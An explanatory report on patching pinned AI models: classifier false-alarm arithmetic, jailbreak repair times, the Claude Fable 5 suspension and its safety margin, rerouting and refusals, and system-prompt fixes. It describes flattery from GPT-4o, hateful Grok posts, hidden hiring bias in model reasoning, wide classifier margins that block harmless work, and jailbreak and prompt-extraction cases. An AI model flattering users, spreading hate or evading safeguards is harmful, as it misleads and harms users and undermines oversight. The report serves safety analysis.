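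OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better than a model that reasons from the policy, especially on complex risks. Sharma and colleagues also found that their trained classifiers blocked more attacks, refused fewer harmless requests and cost less to run than an ordinary Claude model instructed to act as a classifier.

Reasoning also takes time. *LPG* (2026), a paper on faster policy-reading filters, found that classifiers that write out their reasoning were more than ten times slower than the alternatives, too slow to check live conversations. On policies supplied at run time, *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning classifiers did only 3–4% better than others. It suggested using reasoning only when the policy is new or has changed. OpenAI limits how often it runs the Safety Reasoner by using small, fast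 classifiers to choose what it examines. In some cases, the Safety Reasoner can intervene only after the user has received the answer.

A developer patching a pinned version can combine the two approaches by adding a paragraph to the policy on the day of the report, then training a faster classifier over the following days to do the same job. The policy edit works only if the small classifier in front passes the suspicious exchange to the policy reader, which it may not do if the attack is new. Edited policies also need testing, since a sentence that permits solvents might change decisions about other chemicals. The model's written reasoning helps with this testing, but OpenAI warns that it can include invented content that doesn't reflect the policy.

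### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a hypothetical service handles 10 million exchanges a day, and 100 of them are harmful in the way the classifier is meant to catch. The classifier catches 95 of them and misses 5. If it also flags 0.05% of the harmless exchanges, it raises about 5,000 false alarms a day, and only one alarm in 54 is correct. If it flags 0.38% of them, it raises about 38,000 false alarms a day, and only one alarm in 401 is correct.

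The share of correct alarms is

b × c / (b × c + (1 − b) × f),

where b is the base rate (the share of exchanges that are harmful), c is the share of those that the classifier catches, and f is the false-positive rate. Here b is 0.00001. Because it is so small, f matters far more than c. Catching all 100 harmful exchanges instead of 95 would barely change the proportion. For half the alarms to be correct, the classifier could flag only about one harmless exchange in 105,000. With a common type of misuse, the same classifier would look much better. If 10,000 exchanges a day were harmful and f were 0.05%, about two alarms in three would be correct.

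The choice of threshold therefore depends on which mistakes the developer prefers. Suppose a higher threshold would halve the 5,000 false alarms but catch 90 harmful exchanges instead of 95. The developer would spare 500 harmless requests for each additional harmful one it let through. Most people would keep the lower threshold for instructions that could help someone spread a disease, but probably not for rude jokes. It therefore makes sense to set a separate threshold for each category of harm, and to revisit it when that category becomes more or less common.

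Human reviewers can't check every alarm before the user gets an answer. At three minutes each, 5,095 alarms take about 255 hours, or 32 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. At the higher false-positive rate, the service would need about 238 reviewers. Since nearly every alarm concerns an innocent user, the automatic response should be one that an innocent user can tolerate. Blocking one answer may be acceptable, and so may sending the request to another model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Closing the account because of one alarm would be wrong about 98% of the time, even at the lower false-positive rate. Reviewers are more useful if they look at a sample of alarms to see which harmless topics the classifier keeps flagging, and at the few cases where several alarms point to the same user.

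A cascade can be seen as automating the same triage. Cunningham's probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, which would be 550,000 exchanges a day in this example. That is too many for a human team to read, but a second classifier could reduce them to about 5,000.

Reviewers can't find the missed attacks this way. Among nearly 10 million exchanges that raised no alarm, 5 are harmful, and a random sample of 10,000 has about a 0.5% chance of including any of them. The developer can therefore learn a lot about false positives from live traffic, but very little about the share of attacks the classifier catches. To measure that share, the developer needs people to attack the system deliberately. Cunningham and colleagues advise developers to repeat such tests regularly, because a classifier can do well on artificial tests by overfitting to them.

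### Why time to repair matters

Determined attackers still find gaps in every system on the market. Even if a system catches 95% of attacks on average, it may catch almost none from someone with a working jailbreak, who can reuse it until the developer repairs the gap.

The number of harmful exchanges that get through is roughly the daily rate multiplied by the days until the patch. Those days include the time to discover the attack, build and test a new classifier, and deploy it. Anthropic reported in 2025 that it could create a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in one to two hours, but deployment sometimes took days. Such repairs often took 1 to 10 days in total. Attacks that required a new type of defence could take weeks or months to fix.

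Suppose an attack lets through 40 harmful exchanges a day. The developer learns of it after 6 days, spends about 2.5 hours building and testing an updated classifier, and takes 3 more days to deploy it. About 364 harmful exchanges get through in those 9.1 days. Training the classifier twice as fast would prevent less than one of them, while discovering the attack 3 days earlier would prevent 120.

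Anthropic puts a lot of effort into finding jailbreaks. Its 2025 report describes bounties of $1,500 to $26,000 for universal jailbreaks, contractors who watch forums and black markets, and slower, more powerful classifiers that review conversations afterwards.

The daily number of harmful exchanges rarely stays constant. If an attack spreads online and its use doubles every two days from 10 harmful exchanges a day, about 890 get through in 10 days but only about 130 in the first 5. Halving the repair time from 10 days to 5 would then prevent 85% of the harm, compared with 50% at a constant rate.

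In May 2025, Anthropic expected a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on at most one day in every five to ten (37 to 73 days a year). The company considered this tolerable because it expected someone without expertise to need dozens of answers over weeks or months to build a weapon, and each repair would interrupt the work. The company acknowledges in its report that this assumption could be wrong. A person might get a complete plan out of the model in one short gap and carry it out without further help. Someone might also keep a jailbreak private, in which case the developer may not know there is anything to repair.

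According to Peng and colleagues, whether patching after an attack is enough depends on how much harm a single failure can do. If each harmful answer does a little damage, the developer can learn from the first few and prevent most of the rest. But a patch comes too late when one answer could be catastrophic, so the developer has to rely on the protection that was in place before the attack.

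## Refusing or rerouting flagged requests: the Claude Fable 5 patch

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it used classifiers to flag certain requests and had an older model answer them, because Fable 5 was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any model the company had previously offered to the public. Three days later the US government intervened over a jailbreak, and Anthropic took Fable 5 offline. It brought the model back on 1 July with a new classifier. Under Anthropic's policy on model IDs, the weights behind claude-fable-5 stayed the same.

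### One set of weights, two products

Anthropic offers the same weights under two names, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and at first went only to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for people who defend important software, while Fable 5 was available to everyone. At launch, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.8 would answer in place of Fable 5 when a request concerned cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, or distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model). Anthropic promised to tell users when this happened, which in its early data was in fewer than 5% of sessions.

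The cyber safeguards use the two-stage design described in the previous section, a probe followed by a separate classifier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models reports a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, in which Mythos 5 wrote a working exploit (code that uses a flaw to take control of a program) in 221 of 250 attempts. Opus 4.8 did so in 22. Anthropic says Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on such tasks because the classifiers keep triggering, but its weights are no weaker than those of Mythos 5, so anyone who gets past the classifiers has access to Mythos 5's capability.

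The safeguards can also trigger late. In another exploit-writing test, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns. A long task may look like ordinary programming until enough of it is visible.

Before the launch, outside testers had mixed success against the safeguards. Participants in a public bug bounty made about 100,000 attempts on a version of Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards. They found two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task, but no universal jailbreak. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Fable 5's final safeguards and found a jailbreak for single questions within a few hours. After about two more days, its testers sometimes got the model to complete several steps of an attack, but could not reliably get it to complete a whole one. The institute warned that these results were interim and did not measure how Fable 5 compared with other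 models. Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and planned to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public.

### From the Amazon report to the return on 1 July

Researchers at Amazon found a much smaller jailbreak, which got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Friday 12 June, requiring Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

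Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the report with the government and Amazon. It gave the same tasks to other models, and several weaker ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had given access only to routine defensive work. That would put the technique at or near the bottom of the company's later severity scale.

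The comparison shows only that weaker models could find the reported flaws. The same technique might also have worked on software where only Fable 5 would have found anything. In a test described in the system card, Anthropic had models look for flaws from about 830 starting points in open-source software, without hints about where the flaws were. Mythos 5 at least crashed the program in 80.0% of cases, and Opus 4.8 in 61.5%. The stronger model therefore has an advantage at finding flaws, though a much smaller one than at exploiting them. If the technique mostly unlocked finding flaws, as Anthropic maintains, an attacker would have gained some help with that, but not the ability to exploit them that had made the company cautious.

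Anthropic nevertheless trained a classifier to recognise the behaviour in the Amazon report, and says the new version blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, it says, the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. Anthropic admitted that the change also causes more false positives during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day, 19 days after the suspension.

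The 99% figure applies to one technique. Anthropic does not say how many attempts it is based on or how much the testers varied the prompts, so the rate may be lower for altered versions of the attack. Retrying also raises an attacker's chance of success. If 1% of attempts succeeded, independently of one another, 69 attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, however, and many blocked requests from one account ought to attract attention.

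Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tested the safeguards for the government before and after the change and agrees that they are "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic gives no test results from CAISI. The comparison with weaker models and the 99% figure also come from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in returning the product to sale. The government lifted the controls, which suggests that officials were satisfied but does not show what standard they applied. CAISI's praise for the earlier safeguards is also hard to interpret without numbers, because the UK institute had early success against the launch version.

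### The safety margin

Much of what Fable 5's cyber classifiers blocked was harmless, as Anthropic intended. Anthropic sorts requests from clearly benign to clearly harmful. Ambiguous requests fall in between, such as a request to find security flaws, which could come from a defender or an attacker. The classifiers block harmful and ambiguous requests, as well as a band of probably benign ones that Anthropic calls the safety margin. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

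A simplified example with invented numbers shows why this helps. Suppose every request has a true danger score from 0 to 100, and real danger begins at 70. A jailbreak disguises requests so that the classifier scores them 25 points too low. If the classifier blocks requests it scores at 60 or more, a disguised request with a true score of 80 is scored at 55 and gets through. If the classifier blocks from 30 upwards, it stops the same request, and the jailbreak works only for requests with a true score below 55, which aren't dangerous. In general, a jailbreak reaches dangerous material only if it lowers scores by more than the margin between the blocking threshold and the point where real danger begins.

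This protection also makes some honest users' harmless requests fail. In the example, these are all the undisguised requests between 30 and 70. The margin does little against a universal jailbreak, which heavily disguises every kind of request, or against a harmful request that the classifier rates as low-risk even without a disguise.

Anthropic classes the Amazon technique, and every other Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June, as minor because the requests that got through came from the margin or sometimes from the ambiguous band. On this account, the margin had worked on 12 June, because someone had broken the outer part of the defence and reached nothing of great value. The government still treated the break as a reason to stop exports. A developer that blocks harmless requests as a safety margin therefore has to explain the margin beforehand, or outsiders may take any request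 that gets through as a failure of the whole system.

### Loosening the safeguards in August and September

Anthropic revised the biology safeguards first. It had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked so that it could release the model weeks or months earlier than if it had waited for a precise classifier. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026), Anthropic announced that it had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe exempt benign uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In its own tests, biology-related switches to another model fell by about 85%. Fable 5 could now interpret a patient's laboratory results or help a student with cell biology. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to another model, by then Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged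 that professional biologists and drug developers could not yet use Fable 5 for their research.

The model ID stayed the same throughout. Opus 4.8 probably answered a medical question sent to claude-fable-5 in June, while Fable 5 itself probably answered the same question in late August. For a medical app, this difference, which came from a classifier, could be as large as an upgrade to a new model.

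An 85% drop in switches does not show whether the classifier also misses more dangerous requests. Anthropic says it verified that the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research (work that could serve good or bad ends), but it published no miss rate, the share of harmful requests that the classifier lets through. Its diagram of the change shows the boundary moving towards the dangerous end, which leaves a thinner margin. By Anthropic's reasoning, a thinner margin gives less protection against minor jailbreaks unless the classifier has become better at telling requests apart. Anthropic says the classifier has improved in this way, and miss rates from before and after the change would have let readers judge that claim.

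For cybersecurity, the improvement came with a different model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September with new weights and, as Digital Pakistan reports, the new ID claude-fable-5-1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports the company's claim of roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session for some users. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* describes it as 60% fewer false positives. These are different quantities because an intervention can be correct, though they would be nearly equal if almost every intervention had been a mistake. Commercial pressure was one reason to act. The founder of a company that routes requests among models told Axios that his customers wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

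Some of the improvement came from changing the rules. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the model may look for vulnerabilities for any user in source code, the readable form in which programmers write. The classifiers still block searches in compiled programs, because attackers are more likely than defenders to lack the source. They trigger less often on plainly defensive work, such as repairing a known flaw. Anthropic says that it chose a wider safety margin because the new model is more capable, and that Fable 5.1 still triggers the classifiers more often than Opus 5 does.

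The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities. Anthropic does not say whether the researchers gave it source code, but if they did, its successor was allowed by September to do most of what had led to the June suspension. The policy now even permits the model to write inputs that demonstrate a flaw, but not working exploits.

The four figures that Anthropic has given for Fable 5 and its successor measure different things:

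| Figure | What it counts | What Anthropic has published on misses |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% (June) | Sessions in which Fable 5 hands over to another model | No rate for live traffic; an automated attacker completed 5% of short offensive tasks |
| Over 99% (June) | Blocked uses of the technique in the Amazon report | Under 1% for that technique, nothing on variants |
| About 85% fewer (August) | Biology-related switches across Anthropic's products | No rate |
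| About 60% fewer (September) | Cyber interventions or false positives per session with Fable 5.1 | No rate for live traffic; top score on an in-house set of harmful examples |

The evidence is best for Fable 5.1. Besides using the in-house set, Anthropic had an automated attacker make up to 400 calls per task and found the model about as resistant as Fable 5. The testing company Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and got no complete exploit from it alone, though in four sessions it got one with the help of a second, weaker model. But Fable 5.1 is not a patch for a pinned claude-fable-5. An integrator who wants the improvement in the form Anthropic tested has to move to new weights, which may differ in other ways.

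### What the integrator receives

Suppose a company sells a software review tool pinned to claude-fable-5. A customer uploads a compiled library his firm bought years ago and asks whether it contains a flaw an intruder could use. The request is legitimate, but the cyber classifier flags it.

According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, software that sends a refused request receives a normal response with HTTP status code 200, which means success. The answer is empty, and the stop_reason field contains "refusal". A second field gives the category, here "cyber", and a sentence of explanation that the software can show to the customer. The other named categories are biology, help with developing competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, and general harms. Some refusals have no category.

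A program that checks only for error codes, and not the stop_reason field, will miss a refusal. The customer then sees a blank page while the company's monitoring shows a healthy service. Anthropic advises integrators to count both refusals and the answers supplied by a fallback model, and to set an alert on the gap between the two numbers.

The API switches models only if the integrating company asks it to. The company can set a parameter called fallbacks to "default", which lets Anthropic pick a model based on the category of the refusal, or it can list up to three models itself. If the company has chosen the default, the API reruns the customer's request on Opus 4.8 and returns a single response. The response lists claude-opus-4-8 as the model that answered, and a marker at the start records that claude-fable-5 declined for the reason "cyber". Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and may also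 decline, in which case the customer gets the second refusal.

A classifier may stop Fable 5 in the middle of an answer that the customer is already reading. If a fallback is in place, Opus 4.8 continues from the text on the screen. Anthropic tells integrators to discard the partial answer if there is no fallback. If Opus 4.8 is overloaded, the API returns the refusal and a suggested model to try later, so a company with many flagged requests also needs enough capacity on the fallback model.

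The customer's next message, a harmless request for a short summary for his manager, goes straight to Opus 4.8. For about an hour after a switch, the API keeps sending the conversation to the model that took over, because the flagged request is still in the text and Fable 5 would probably be stopped again. This second answer has no marker, since no model declined anything on that turn. Only the model's name and the usage record show that Fable 5 was not involved. Anthropic doesn't guarantee this routing, and the API may try Fable 5 again at any time.

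For a refusal before any output, billing depends on the category. Suppose the library and the question come to 20,000 tokens, which cost 20 cents to read at Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens. Because this was a cyber refusal, the company pays nothing for the attempt and only the normal price for the answer from Opus 4.8. A biology refusal would cost the full 20 cents. If the block had come after 1,000 tokens of answer, at $50 per million, the company would pay 25 cents in either category, plus the cost of the answer from Opus 4.8. Declined attempts also count towards the company's volume limits.

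Anthropic charges for early refusals in three categories: biology, competing AI development and reasoning extraction. It says the charge disrupts large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards, and that it chose categories where it measures few false positives. Cybersecurity is not one of them, which is a rough indication that the classifiers make more mistakes there. Biologists are still charged when their harmless questions are flagged by mistake.

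An integrator with a pinned version can let flagged requests be refused, which leaves the customer without an answer, or send them to a fallback model that it may never have tested with its prompts. The default fallback can also change without notice, as the biology fallback did when it moved from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. For a company that pinned its model to keep behaviour stable, it makes sense to name a fallback model and test the product with it too.

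Anthropic's own apps, by contrast, switch models automatically unless the user turns this off, according to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help page about Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. The app shows a notice when it switches and labels the answer with the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays with the less capable model until the user changes it back. The classifiers also check files, search results and stored memories, so a document can cause a switch even when the user has typed nothing suspicious.

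### The safeguard that users could not see

For one subject, building frontier language models, Anthropic originally planned not to notify users of its safeguards. If someone asked for help with the systems that train these models, for example, or with designing chips for machine learning, Fable 5 would still answer, but less well. Anthropic wrote in the first version of the system card that the safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and that no other model would take over. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, quoted the passage on 10 June, the day after the release.

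The passage gives three examples of possible methods, but Anthropic did not say which it applied to which requests. Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives. A steering vector is a list of numbers added to the model's activations to push its answers in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights, often extra ones alongside the originals, to change the model's behaviour. Fine-tuning is unusual in a safeguard around a fixed model. If Anthropic switched trained adjustments on for some requests and off for others, two slightly different models would be answering under one ID.

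Anthropic estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Together, these figures imply a large effect on a few customers. If 0.1% of organisations accounted for all the affected traffic and each sent an average number of requests, about 30% of their requests would have got a weakened answer. The real share was probably lower, because organisations that build AI models are likely to be heavy users.

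In the system card, Anthropic explains that it is concerned about speeding up AI development, and particularly about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own without comparable safeguards. It says it remains uncertain how severe this risk is. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and the company argued that a technical barrier would stop the people most willing to break that rule.

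In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) reported for Fortune that critics objected within hours. Users expect a tool to do what they ask or tell them that it won't. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly released models, called the secret loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while obstructing everybody else, which would increase the imbalance of power.

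The security argument for hiding a safeguard is that a visible block lets attackers know when a wording has failed, so they can try another. Anthropic's own automated attackers use this feedback. But secrecy also hides the classifier's mistakes. A researcher who gets a weak answer to a harmless question about training a small model would blame the model or her own prompt and would not know to report the mistake. Anthropic relies on such reports to narrow its other classifiers. Hidden weakening can also distort measurements, since anyone who tested Fable 5 on AI research tasks might have mistaken the safeguard's effect for the model's ability.

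Anthropic backed down almost immediately. On 10 June a spokesperson told Goldman that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. The system card's corrections for 11 June list the replacement, a classifier that sends these requests to an Opus model. The API returns a refusal in the category for competing AI development and uses a fallback if the integrator has set one. The change answered the complaint about secrecy, but Howard's objection still applies because Anthropic can use Fable 5 for this work and outsiders cannot.

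OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in September 2025, when it began moving individual ChatGPT messages from GPT-4o to another model if a conversation became sensitive or emotional. Some users who had chosen GPT-4o noticed and complained that nobody had told them. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, replied that the switch applied to one message at a time and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. OpenAI wanted a model that would handle distress more carefully, while Anthropic wanted one with less knowledge of dangerous subjects. OpenAI's switch was also shorter than Anthropic's, which can last for the rest of a conversation. But ChatGPT users had to suspect a switch before asking about it, whereas Anthropic's apps now label the rerouted answer.

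## Correcting behaviour with injected instructions

An injected instruction can sometimes make the pinned model write a better answer, whereas a classifier can only block the answer or send the request to another model. The developer adds a few sentences to the text that precedes the user's message, which changes the model's output without changing its weights. This suits flaws in tone or wording, such as flattery or odd word choices, where the answers are usable enough that nobody would want to block them.

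### Why a sentence can change a model at once

A model trained on a wide range of text can write in many different ways, and an instruction makes some of them more likely. If the text begins with a request for blunt criticism, the model becomes less likely to begin a compliment and more likely to begin an objection. This requires no further training and takes effect from the next request.

The effect can be large. In July 2025 OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT, in which the model asks a pupil questions and gives hints instead of doing the homework. OpenAI said it built the mode from custom system instructions written with teachers. Willison got ChatGPT to reveal the instructions, which were fairly short. The model could already teach this way, and the instructions made it do so by default.

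An instruction can also supply a fact, such as today's date, but not a skill that the model didn't acquire in training. For example, a reminder to write secure code helps only as far as the model can recognise insecure code.

The model's obedience also comes from training. Models learn from examples and rewards to give system prompts precedence. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that engineers do not program this precedence. *IH-Challenge* (2026), a dataset for this kind of training, uses the priority order system, developer, user, tool, where "developer" means the integrator. Instructions at each level apply only within the limits set by the levels above. If the system message requires English and the integrator's message sets a limit of 50 words, the user can ask for a short poem but not for one in Spanish. A pinned version may have learned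 this order well or badly, and further training can't improve it because its weights are fixed.

### Where the developer can add text

The developer writes the whole system prompt for its own apps and can change it at any time. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its Claude chat apps, with an archive going back to Claude 3. Developers also supply instructions with tools that run on the customer's computer, such as OpenAI's coding agent Codex, but the customer can read and edit those instructions.

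With a raw API call, the integrator writes the prompt. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises integrators to define the model's personality and way of working themselves. A correction to ChatGPT's prompt therefore doesn't reach their products. The developer can still put text in front of the integrator's prompt, and OpenAI appears to have done this with GPT-5. In August 2025 Willison asked the model for the date through the API, without a prompt of his own, and got the right answer, which the weights could not have contained. When he added an instruction to speak French, the model answered in French and still gave the right date. Another user extracted what seems to be the rest of the hidden text, which included a default level of detail of 3 out of 10 and an instruction to defer to the integrator's wishes about length. Willison could not confirm the text but thought it was probably accurate,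 and he wanted OpenAI to document everything it feeds into the model.

Suppose the developer tries to reduce a pinned model's flattery by adding a hidden instruction not to praise users' work. A children's writing app that relies on encouragement would become colder, even though its model ID hadn't changed. The developer could apply the instruction by default and let integrators override it, but then any prompt that asks for warmth would disable it, even in products where the flattery does harm.

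### Goblins in GPT-5.5

A case from April 2026 shows how far an instruction can correct a flaw in the weights. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model's verbal habits and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time.

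The habit got worse with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again. Users could choose an optional personality called "Nerdy", whose system prompt called for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

The Nerdy prompt was only part of the cause. OpenAI compared training answers that contained the creature words with answers to the same tasks that didn't. One reward signal, meant to encourage the Nerdy style, scored the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined. Training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. OpenAI attributes this to later training, which it says can spread a rewarded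 habit, especially when the model's own answers become training examples.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking's answers dropped. This was also a patch, although it removed an instruction instead of adding one. If Nerdy users then got the same kind of answers as everyone else, goblin mentions should have fallen by about two thirds. The weights produced the remaining third without the Nerdy prompt.

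For later models, OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and its training examples contained many goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The model never had a Nerdy setting after launch, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI's employees noticed this as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex. The company then added a sentence to Codex's instructions prohibiting talk of these six creatures, and of animals in general, unless they are clearly relevant to the user's query. Gizmodo's *Never Talk About Goblins* reports that the sentence appears twice in the published instructions.

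OpenAI also published a command for users who want GPT-5.5 to mention goblins again. It takes the model's instructions from a file on the user's computer, deletes every line that contains the word "goblins" and starts Codex with the rest. The habit is still in the weights, so it returns when the line is gone. An integrator who calls GPT-5.5 through the API writes a different prompt and doesn't get Codex's instruction at all. This matters little for a verbal tic, but a safeguard against dangerous help would be useless if users could delete it. OpenAI did not publish the rate of creature mentions with and without the instruction, so outsiders can't tell how well the instruction works.

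### GPT-4o: a new prompt, then the old weights

A year earlier, OpenAI had used an instruction as a stopgap. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the flaw to training. The update combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, automated evaluations and a trial with a small number of users gave good results. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but no evaluation measured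 sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update anyway.

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt. On Monday it began to return ChatGPT to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) shows that the old prompt instructed the model to try to match the user's "vibe", while the new one instructed it to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later confirmed that the old wording hadn't caused the flattery, and other observers said the phrase had been in the prompt for much longer. People had suspected it because an OpenAI employee had said that the launch prompt had unintended effects. Prompts are easy to blame by mistake because people can read them but can't read the weights. Running the updated weights without the phrase would have shown that the flattery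 remained.

OpenAI says the new prompt relieved much of the problem but gives no measurement. The company started replacing the weights the next day, so it evidently did not consider the prompt sufficient. OpenAI's written rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) he was concerned that OpenAI had released a model whose goals differed so clearly from the ones the company wanted.

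The rollback was possible because "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT was the name of a product default. OpenAI had given it five major updates in a year without changing the name, and it still had the earlier weights. The rollback changed which set of weights ChatGPT used, without altering the weights themselves. A developer can't do this under a pinned ID, because the ID must always refer to the same set. If OpenAI had released the sycophantic weights as a dated snapshot, integrators who pinned it would have continued to get sycophantic responses. OpenAI could then have added an instruction, recommended a different snapshot or withdrawn this one. Replacing GPT-5.5 with the previous model would not have removed the goblin habit, since GPT-5.4 had it too.

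### Grok and the instructions that did harm

An instruction, even a bad one, reaches all users almost immediately. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Adolf Hitler in posts on the social network X. It also suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hate online, according to ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts*. xAI said an update had unexpectedly brought back deprecated instructions, as quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The instructions were live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

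xAI ran ablations, which are tests that remove one component at a time and compare the results, and identified three responsible lines, which Willison (2025) reproduces. One described Grok as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, which in a hateful thread meant writing something hateful. The last told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. None of the lines mentions Hitler or calls for hatred, but according to xAI, they led Grok to set aside its core values in order to be engaging, and to reinforce whatever opinions the user had already expressed.

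Reading a prompt was again a poor way to find the fault. Willison first suspected a different line in xAI's published prompts, one that told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. The published prompts did not include the phrase about offending people.

xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model", as Wccftech reports. This is a fair description of the trigger but not of the whole fault. Ian Bicking, a programmer whom Willison quotes, objected that a small change to the system prompt can't push other companies' models into racism. That may be too generous to the other models, but an instruction only selects from what a model can already do, and Grok's weights made these posts easy to reach. Deleting the lines ended the incident without making the weights any harder to push.

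Within days of releasing Grok 4, xAI was using instructions to correct its behaviour. When users asked for its surname, the model searched the web and found a meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said. xAI told the model to rely on its own analysis and not to trust outside sources about its identity, then had to add "even when asked" to the second instruction. Other side effects of prompt changes, such as a drop in code quality, are harder to notice.

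### Hiring bias: instructions against edits to the activations

Neither OpenAI nor xAI published measurements of how well these instructions worked. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) measured how well instructions against discrimination worked. They asked models to decide which job applicants should get an interview. They used real CVs but changed the names so that the same CV seemed to come from a Black or a White person, or from a man or a woman. They measured bias as the difference between the two groups' interview rates.

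Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed set of fairness principles. When the prompt contained little more than the CV and the task, the gap between Black and White applicants was under 2 percentage points for all four open models. The researchers then added the name and location of a real company, such as Meta, and a description of its culture from its careers page. With the same instructions, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gap reached 15 points for some combinations of model, added details and instruction.

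Where bias appeared, it favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. Meta's description includes phrases about diversity, but the bias persisted when the researchers deleted them. When the commercial models reasoned before they answered, the racial gap disappeared, but it returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Their written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, so an output classifier would have had nothing to detect. This was true even for 63 CVs that the researchers examined closely, on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed.

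Every prompt contained an anti-bias instruction, so the main comparison measures how much bias remained, not how much the instructions removed. The instructions may have helped a little in the realistic setting. A patch can pass a simple test and then fail when an integrator adds a few ordinary sentences, which is worrying for developers because they can't test every combination of details in advance. Detecting the failure also takes a lot of data. If about half of all applicants get interviews, an auditor would need roughly 9,800 separate applicants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 2 percentage points. Fewer are needed if the auditor tests the same CV under two names.

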